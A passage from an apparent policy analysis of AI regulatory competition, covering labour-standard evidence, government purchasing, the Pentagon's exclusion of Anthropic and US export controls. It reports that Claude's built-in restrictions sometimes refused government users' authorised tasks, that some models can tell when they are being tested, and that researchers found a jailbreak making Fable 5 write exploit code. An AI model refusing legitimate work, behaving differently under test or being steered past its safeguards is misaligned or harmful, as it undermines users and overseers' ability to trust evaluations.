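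### Evidence from labour and environmental rules

Governments have long worried that companies will move to places with weaker rules. Marwala's article for United Nations University applies this worry to AI but gives no data on how many developers have moved. Labour and environmental rules have a longer record.

Research on labour rules supports both a race to the bottom and a California effect. *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2013) studied 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 and found that a country tended to weaken its labour standards when others weakened theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) examined 90 developing countries over nearly the same period and found that those exporting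 to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger laws themselves. The link with actual labour practices was weaker.

Together, the two studies suggest that trade can improve written laws while competition weakens their enforcement. If AI follows the same pattern, safety frameworks will spread faster than careful testing. Mistral's and xAI's signatures are consistent with this, but two companies are weak evidence.

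Environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology, according to a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato that Abiri cites. Factories are expensive to move, and the cost of controlling pollution is often small compared with wages, transport costs and the value of access to customers.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner objected that there was little evidence for a race to the bottom. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), he argued that governments with large markets still decide how strict global rules will be. Rules spread when the United States and the EU agree on them, but otherwise each promotes its own, as happened with genetically modified food. This also counts against simple versions of the Brussels effect, because the EU's large market is not enough to spread its rules if the United States wants different ones.

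Drezner's account fits the current split over AI well. American developers mostly accept the EU's Code, their government resists international regulation, and Chinese developers have signed nothing. But a government that can choose strict rules may not do so. The evidence on factories is also only partly reassuring about AI. Low wages mainly hurt workers in the country that permits them, and those workers may eventually vote or strike for change. The victims of a dangerous model may live anywhere, so the developer's government has less reason to tighten its rules. A developer can also serve customers from another country without building a factory there.

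An AI company that relocates is still bound by rules on what it sells. Labour rules usually apply where people work, so a company can escape them by moving, but the EU AI Act applies where a developer puts its model on the market. A developer that moves from Paris to Dubai still has to comply if it wants European customers.

### The case for deregulating to win

A good argument for lighter rules is that if a country delays its own developers and a less careful rival catches up, it loses influence without making the world safer. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, warned against "European-style regulations" that would hold back American developers in the race with China. Early rules may also require tests that soon prove useless, and large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than small ones. Abiri, who opposes deregulation, acknowledges that the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American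 banking law, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

Abiri calls giving up safety rules to win this race the "Regulation Sacrifice". Abiri argues that it makes sense only if the resulting lead lasts, safety rules slow developers significantly, and arriving first without those rules makes the country safer, and rejects all three assumptions.

The first assumption is partly wrong. Abiri reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% in a public ranking in January 2024, and by 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. But gaps on an old test shrink when both models answer nearly everything correctly, and in April 2026 CAISI still put DeepSeek about eight months behind the frontier.

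Chinese developers reach each level of capability within months, as Abiri says, but by then the leaders have moved on, so a lead can last for years. Its value depends on what a country can do with eight months. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, even a short lead could grow, which is the best reason to worry about delay.

Abiri supports the second assumption with some good examples and some poor ones. IBM reported that common data standards cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%, but IBM sells AI governance products. A survey in which 57% of institutional investors welcomed regulatory clarity was about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies rather than AI. British financial firms that completed a supervised testing programme attracted more investment than others, but the regulator chose the participants, which may have been more promising from the start.

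Chinese developers do face rules. Baidu had to hold back its chatbot ERNIE Bot for roughly six months while regulators completed a security assessment. A delay that long would erase three-quarters of a developer's eight-month lead if its rivals kept working. Once the paperwork was standardised, most leading Chinese models passed within weeks. How long a review delays a release therefore depends heavily on how well the government runs it.

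The third assumption is the weakest, at least for safeguards that protect a country from its own developers. Abiri argues that abandoning checks on dangerous models would make cyberattacks and biological weapons easier for everyone, including the country's enemies. Releasing such a model a month earlier does not make the country safer. Abiri's argument supports keeping safeguards while competing, but the conclusion that "the only way to win this game is not to play" goes too far, because a country that withdraws leaves the outcome to less careful rivals.

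Some rules meet both sides' criteria. Publishing a safety framework takes a leading developer very little time, and a short review with a fixed deadline takes a predictable amount. An open-ended review by an understaffed agency could use up a developer's lead while finding few dangers. In Abiri's example of American drug approvals, the median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge companies fees and set target dates for its decisions. The EU's 36-person unit might likewise become faster and more thorough if it had more staff.

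## Government purchasing rules

A government can also set safety conditions by refusing to buy AI that does not meet them. It can often do this within weeks and without a new law, but the conditions bind only companies that want its business. It can use the same power to remove safeguards. In 2026 the US military told its AI suppliers to drop their own limits on how it used their models, and excluded Anthropic for keeping two of its limits.

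### From tender to termination

Suppose a ministry wants software that summarises benefit claims. Its tender describes the job and any tests that bidders must pass. The contract makes the winner's promises binding, such as reporting serious errors or giving notice before replacing the underlying model. The ministry tests the software before staff rely on it and again after each replacement, because a new model can behave differently under the same product name. A right to audit lets the ministry inspect the supplier's records. If the supplier breaks its promises, the ministry can withhold payment, demand a correction or end the contract.

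The winning bidder may rent its model from a cloud company, which gets it from a developer in another country. The ministry has a contract only with the bidder, so a duty to report errors binds the developer only if the bidder and the cloud company each include it in their own contracts, which lawyers call a flow-down. A foreign developer that refuses the duty breaks no law, but the bidder then has to find another model.

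The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many US agencies, proposed a contract clause on AI in 2026. Its draft of 6 March would have made contractors disclose the AI systems they used in their work, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) warned that the clause might also reach subcontractors and "service providers". Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the draft would have overridden a seller's own commercial terms on AI. Those terms can include a usage policy that forbids dangerous applications, so the clause could have removed a seller's safety limits.

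GSA first gave contractors two weeks to comment on the clause. They objected, and in June GSA published a narrower version that applies only when a large language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. In August the contractors' group CGP (2026) still objected that the clause departed from normal commercial practice. A buyer can write a rule quickly but may have to negotiate with suppliers it needs.

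### Civilian purchasing in the United States, Europe and Japan

Two White House budget office memoranda from April 2025 set the main US rules for civilian agencies. One covers "high-impact" uses of AI, such as decisions about benefits. Agencies must test systems before putting them to these uses, assess their effects, monitor them and stop using any that do not comply. The other memorandum, on purchasing, directs agencies to avoid dependence on a single supplier, to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent, and to favour AI made in the United States. A presidential order of July 2025 also requires agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

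Government purchasing rules mostly concern what a model does for the agency buying it. They do not require the developer to test whether the same model could help another customer build a biological weapon. An agency has good reason to demand accurate summaries, but testing for weapons risks mostly benefits people outside the agency.

In the EU, a network of public buyers supported by the European Commission publishes model contract clauses for AI. The full version, updated in 2025, covers high-risk systems and requires suppliers to manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and submit to audits. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that adopts them can hold a supplier to many of the AI Act's high-risk duties before those duties take effect in December 2027.

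Japan puts more of the work on government buyers. Under guidelines its Digital Agency issued in May 2025, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and officials use checklists to prepare tenders and contracts for generative AI and can seek expert advice on high-risk uses. This approach depends on officials knowing enough to challenge a supplier's answers, but it is less demanding for small companies than the European clauses.

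A foreign developer can satisfy the European clauses or a Japanese checklist by changing its product, but a preference for American AI gives a careless Chinese company no reason to improve, because safety improvements would not satisfy it.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, often through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave commercial customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce the terms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

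The Pentagon had not treated these limits as a danger. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, then signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new platform, it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two.

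Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits. It said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows forms of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. This objection would remain unless the law changed, whereas better models could resolve the concern about reliability.

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. On 24 February, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.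 The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

### The government's measures

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under those terms, a cloud provider with a defence contract would have had to stop selling Anthropic computing power, even for work unrelated to the military.

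In early March the Pentagon formally excluded Anthropic under two supply-chain laws and gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. It relied on a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, in which Under Secretary Emil Michael argued that Anthropic had become hostile and could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Yet on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Claude also remained in use for targeting in Iran, where the American campaign had begun the day after Trump's order.

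Exclusion threatened far more of Anthropic's income than the contract provided. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, while Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Most of the pressure therefore came from the risk of losing business with contractors and other customers tied to the Pentagon. Purchasing rules normally have a narrow reach, but Hegseth tried to extend this one to companies' private business.

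### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, because each supply-chain law has its own route for legal challenges. The California judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures challenged in her court that month and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused in April to suspend the other exclusion and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one.

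| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | One exclusion, Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors | The other exclusion |
| Who must pose the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Risk from Claude | No evidence that Anthropic could alter a deployed model | A reasonable fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse authorised tasks |
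| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Procedure | Anthropic had no proper chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. An American company that openly refuses a contract term is hard to describe as an adversary planning sabotage, but the 2018 law applied in Washington does not require an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026,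 *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Lin's ruling relied on evidence that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the military has it, whereas the appeals court was more concerned with how Anthropic might design Claude. The Pentagon can protect itself by testing each new version and keeping the old one if the new one refuses legitimate work. These tests are imperfect because some models can tell when someone is testing them. But that weakness affects every supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

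On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The government's appeal against the first California injunction was still open in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

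For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The California ruling lets contractors do other business with Anthropic and stops the civilian agencies it covers from enforcing Trump's ban. Some officials had wanted Anthropic's help even before that ruling. By April, the Pentagon's National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model, and the White House was discussing further cooperation.

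### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract language it published allowed use for all lawful purposes. The language ruled out letting OpenAI's models independently direct autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Axios had reported earlier that week that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

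The limits in OpenAI's contract depend on what "lawful" means. The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a policy the department can rewrite, so a supplier that accepts any lawful use lets its customer change the limits later. OpenAI said its contract referred to the laws and policies in force when it signed, which would prevent this if the courts read it the same way. OpenAI also planned to keep its models on cloud servers and run its own safety systems there, so it may have more practical control than Anthropic had.

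Amodei dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a memo to staff that later leaked. He was criticising a competitor that had just taken the work, and outsiders cannot test his claim without seeing the full contract and how the military uses the models. Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers "never raised" its concerns, but some of their staff evidently shared them. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

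### Who should limit military use?

The government's case rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a company embedded in military systems cannot keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The government also has a practical concern, because a commander under attack cannot wait for a company to answer the telephone. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that it would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits.

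Anthropic replied that it had never tried to stop a particular operation and that the military, not companies, makes military decisions. Its limits set out what it was willing to sell, and it offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic also knows from its own tests where Claude fails, and an officer has to take that knowledge as seriously as a pilot would take an aircraft maker's warning about an untested manoeuvre.

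Both sides are partly right. Anthropic's judgement deserves more weight on reliability, because it has evidence, which the Pentagon can check with its own tests. Surveillance is a political question that neither a supplier nor the department that wants the tool is well placed to settle. Congress could settle it for every supplier at once. Until it does, Anthropic may refuse to sell for that purpose, and the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. The threat to Anthropic's unrelated business went much further than either choice and gives other companies a reason not to ask for limits at all.

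Anthropic's refusal probably did little to keep AI out of surveillance or autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. But it made the terms public, and OpenAI might not have published or tightened its own terms if nobody had been asking what Anthropic had refused.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Anthropic was the first American company the Pentagon declared a supply chain risk. Congress wrote the older of the two laws mainly with foreign threats in mind, and most government bans on AI tools have targeted foreign ones. After DeepSeek's chatbot became popular in January 2025, several governments quickly removed it from official devices.

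| Government | Who may not use it | Main grounds given |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan, early 2025 | Government agencies and critical infrastructure | Information security and data leaving Taiwan |
| Australia, February 2025 | Federal agencies, for all DeepSeek products | An unacceptable security risk, whatever the country of origin |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | Public administration | Weak data protection and the Chinese state's power over companies |
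| United States, December 2025 | The Pentagon, for DeepSeek and some other AI from China and other rival states | Ownership and origin |

Data security alone was a reasonable ground for these governments to ban DeepSeek. The company stores its chatbot's data in China, where the law requires companies to assist the intelligence services, so an official who pastes in a confidential letter may be handing it to a foreign government. None of the governments relied mainly on tests of whether the model resists misuse or attack, and most of the bans came before US testers reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack than American ones.

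That danger largely disappears if an agency downloads DeepSeek's open weights and runs them on its own isolated servers. The Czech cyber security agency therefore exempted some local uses of the open models from its warning. But the model is just as easy to hijack on a Czech server as on a Chinese one. A government worried about hijacking has to test the model and restrict what it can do, wherever it runs. An origin ban covers both dangers, but it excludes Chinese models that pass every test and lets through unsafe models from approved countries.

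The reason for a ban also affects whether the supplier has any incentive to change. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek's app in February 2025 because of how it handled personal data. DeepSeek revised its privacy practices, and downloads resumed in late April. The suspension applied to the whole consumer market, so DeepSeek had more to lose than it would under a government purchasing rule. DeepSeek also knew what it had to fix. The American defence ban offers no similar way to regain access, because it is based on DeepSeek being Chinese, which the company cannot change.

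### When a large buyer raises standards

A buyer needs only one supplier to accept its terms. Suppose four companies can do a job and each has a 70% chance of refusing to drop a safeguard, independently of the others. The chance that all four refuse is about 24%, so the buyer will probably find one that agrees. The companies that refused then lose the sale to the one with the fewest limits. In practice, the decisions aren't independent, because each company sees what happens to the first that refuses. Anthropic's treatment can only have made the next company less likely to refuse.

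The same competition can work in favour of safety. If the buyer demands an extra test, it again needs only one supplier to agree, and the others then have a reason to follow. Anthropic spent 18 months being vetted for its clearance because it could not have supported classified work otherwise. But the buyer has to check the results and must not waive the test for a cheaper or quicker supplier. It also has to want the safeguard. Governments readily pay to protect their own secrets and operations, but they have less reason to pay for tests that mostly protect people in other countries.

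If an agency requires a developer to fix a dangerous capability before it buys a model, other customers may get the safer version too, as with the EU's market rules. The Pentagon's limits on use cannot spread this way, because they apply only to what the Pentagon does. If only one government requires a safety test, a developer with little public business can ignore it. Most of what DeepSeek lost when it was banned from official devices was public business, of which it had little. Several governments buying together would be harder to ignore if they required the same tests.

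## Export controls and export promotion

A government can set conditions on what its companies sell abroad as well as on what it buys. Export controls let it influence foreign companies that its laws do not bind, as long as those companies want its chips or models. The United States has mostly used this power to keep technology away from rivals, and has rarely asked foreign buyers for safety tests in return. In June 2026, it used an export control to restrict a frontier model because of a flaw in the model's safeguards, and the model went offline for all users, including Americans.

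### What an export licence covers

An export licence is permission to send a controlled item to a particular foreign buyer for a stated use. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. S&P Global (2026) reports that the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications to BIS. BIS can refuse an application, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as a ban on resale or a duty to report where exported chips are.

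| Item | What counts as exporting it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Shipping them abroad or moving them between foreign countries | Smuggling, resale and remote rental |
| Model weights (trained parameters) | Sending the files abroad or giving a foreign national a copy | Files are easy to copy |
| Access to a model | Disputed: letting a foreign national use a model that stays on American servers | Checking every user's nationality |
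| Weapons | Selling the weapon, its software or technical help | Many drone parts also have civilian uses |

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Just Security, Commerce has often used such letters for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. The BIS chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the letters do not need formal approval from the other three departments. A letter can therefore take effect within hours, but fewer officials have a chance to notice a mistake.

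### Chips in return for security

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, which offered countries and companies more chips if they accepted American security standards. It divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain and Japan | Mostly without a licence |
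| Most other countries, including India, Saudi Arabia and Poland | Up to a national allocation |
| China, Russia and others under US arms embargoes | Almost none |

For the middle group, BIS would presume approval of licences until a country had used its allocation and then refuse any more, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains. Each country's basic allocation through 2027 was about 50,000 of the leading chips of the time. A government could double it by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security.

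A cloud company could get many more chips by passing a security review. It had to protect its data centres to US government standards and report regularly on its chips. To qualify for the widest approval, it also had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and no more than 7% in any one country of the middle group.

The rule also introduced the first control on model weights, for closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. A stronger open-weight model from China would therefore have exempted some American models, much as a rival's release can lead a company to loosen its own safety policy.

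These standards all concerned theft and diversion, so a data centre could meet them all while its customers trained models without testing for dangerous capabilities.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It said the rule had "stifled American innovation" and would have damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule. As a result, nobody found out how much security foreign companies would have accepted in return for more chips.

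### Chip sales to China and the Gulf

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export some of these chips case by case instead of presuming refusal. The change covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with a "total processing performance" below 21,000, according to JD Supra.

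Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists conditions including sufficient supply for American customers, checks on buyers and safeguards against unauthorised remote use. The Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) adds that BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for chips shipped from outside the United States or transferred within China. The government also charges a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China.

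None of these conditions requires a Chinese developer to test its models. Washington could have asked for more in return for letting Chinese companies buy a large amount of computing power. From December 2025 to May 2026, Commerce approved exports of 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million exporters had applied to send, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged Chinese military backing.

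Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. By late 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Beijing was restricting imports of chips that the United States had agreed to sell, to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped its licensed shipments without explaining why.

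Some members of Congress want tighter control. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) reports that in January a House committee approved a bill that would let Congress review chip exports the way it reviews arms sales. The bill would also keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, off the Chinese market for at least two years.

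The US has required a licence to export advanced chips to the Gulf states since 2023, and it has set the terms deal by deal. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each if they met security and reporting requirements. A private deal can be stricter than a general rule, but companies in other countries cannot read its terms to find out what they would have to do.

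### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did this because it could not reliably check users' nationality.

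The cause was a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension did little to stop attackers from doing the same. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they covered only one technique. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so officials had reason to worry that a broader bypass would give the public the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

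The government's explanation is incomplete. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who blamed the company's response to the concerns. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on a risk evaluation, and said that CAISI, the US testing centre, handles such evaluations. But Anthropic says CAISI tested its safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true if officials considered even one bypass unacceptable. Anthropic objected that such a standard would stop nearly every new release, because no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

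On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June, it lifted the controls on both models. According to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and help develop standards for future models. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

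Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The suspension therefore produced a specific safeguard, though Anthropic might have built the same filter while the model stayed online.

Foreign users lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, until 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to some American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners. Those partners also use the model to find security flaws before attackers do, so the longer wait left them with weaker defences.

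### Is using a model an export?

Commerce relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown notes that using these powers against every foreign national was unprecedented.

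It is also unclear whether answering a user's prompt counts as an export. Under BIS rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

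Commerce's best counterargument is that a rival can use distillation, collecting a model's answers in huge numbers and training its own model on them. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of this. But the export rules already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from this kind of domestic "export", even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. According to the Harvard Law Review, there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly.

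Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued over the order on 23 June. Commerce lifted the order a week later, but Kessler maintained in July that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit models.

The export rules could also encourage developers to choose weaker safeguards. They exempt software that is already widely published, so a developer that put its model weights online might avoid a licence that a developer with filters and monitoring would need.

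### A limited release for GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted similar restrictions without a public order. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners at the government's request. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials approved each partner by name, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says only that the company shared the list with them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month and had not expected such severe limits. OpenAI objected to this process becoming "the long-term default".

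Commerce had cleared a wide release by 8 July, after CAISI ran more tests. The delay disrupted users less than the Fable 5 suspension, because nobody lost a tool they already depended on. A short delay before release is better than a recall when a government wants to check a model.

The two cases also showed developers that if they decline to take part in the White House's voluntary framework for early access to models, Commerce may respond with a licence requirement. Swift (2026) reports in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* that Kessler described the controls on Anthropic as a step towards objective standards for the whole government. A private letter to one company is a poor way to start, because competitors and foreign regulators cannot learn from it what level of jailbreak resistance is good enough. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish technical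 thresholds for the capabilities that concern it.

### Exporting American AI and downloading Chinese AI

The US government is promoting some exports while restricting others. A presidential order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government supports the packages it selects with diplomacy and financing. Each package must include measures to secure its models, but the order does not require tests for dangerous capabilities. The Tech Policy Press article *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* describes a growing conflict between controlling access to advanced AI and spreading it.

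Chinese companies spread their technology more cheaply by publishing weights. A university in Nairobi can download a Chinese model without signing a contract or asking for a licence. The two methods export different safety practices:

| | American model run by its provider | Chinese open-weight model run locally |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards the user receives | Training, filters, monitoring and account bans | Training, plus any filters the user adds |
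| Fixing a flaw after release | The provider can update the model for everyone | Each user has to install a new version |
| Who can cut off access | The provider or the US government | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| Who sees the user's data | The provider may | Only the user |

The American method is better for safety if providers maintain their safeguards. But a foreign government that saw Fable 5 suspended overnight has good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve. Every sudden suspension makes open-weight models more attractive, including those whose developers did little testing. Washington could reduce this effect by giving notice and letting existing users keep access during a review, except when the danger is immediate.

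Developers can also export good practice through the weights themselves, as Moonshot did when it removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training.

### Armed drones and autonomous weapons

Governments have more experience of competing with a less constrained exporter in the arms trade. The 35 members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement founded in 1987, have agreed to refuse nearly all sales of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States turned down requests for armed drones from the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Jordan. China, which is not a member, sold armed drones to all three.

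American restraint did not keep armed drones out of the region, and it deprived Washington of the influence that comes with training crews and inspecting how buyers use their weapons. The United States relaxed its interpretation of the rules in 2020, and in September 2025 the State Department began treating large drones more like crewed aircraft than missiles when reviewing sales. A lax rival did weaken a shared rule in this case, but that does not show the rule was useless, since members applied the same limits to missiles, which had fewer alternative suppliers.

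Because the limits are based on payload and range, they are also badly suited to autonomous weapons. A small drone that selects its own targets may fall far below both. The US list of controlled weapons does cover flight-control systems that let drones operate as a swarm. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries, including Russia but not China, coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, but each member decides its own licences.

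China has required licences for some high-performance civilian drones and parts since 2023, and it bars exporters from selling any civilian drone they know is for military use. Chinese components have still turned up in drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Motors and cameras have so many civilian uses that customs officers cannot tell which ones will end up in weapons.

An arms licence could require the buyer to test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions or to keep an operator able to stop it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets no such conditions and leaves foreign sales to existing rules on sharing military technology, so a foreign army can buy an American autonomous weapon without adopting the directive's reviews.

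### Do controls buy time for safety?

Chip controls have probably slowed Chinese developers, but their effect is hard to separate from that of a later start and smaller budgets. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee and supports controls, predicted that China would "likely overtake us" if Nvidia could sell freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek was about eight months behind in April 2026 is better evidence of a lead than Mast's forecast, but it doesn't show what caused the lead.

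A lead helps safety only if developers use it to be more careful. Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model, which would use about a sixth of an eight-month lead. The Pentagon loosened its safeguards while many observers thought it was ahead. Chip controls give the lead to American companies as a group, but each still has to worry about the others. If Anthropic is two weeks behind OpenAI, a Chinese delay gives OpenAI no extra time to test. To turn a national lead into safety work, the government would need to require all American developers to wait together.

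### Do controls make rivals less careful?

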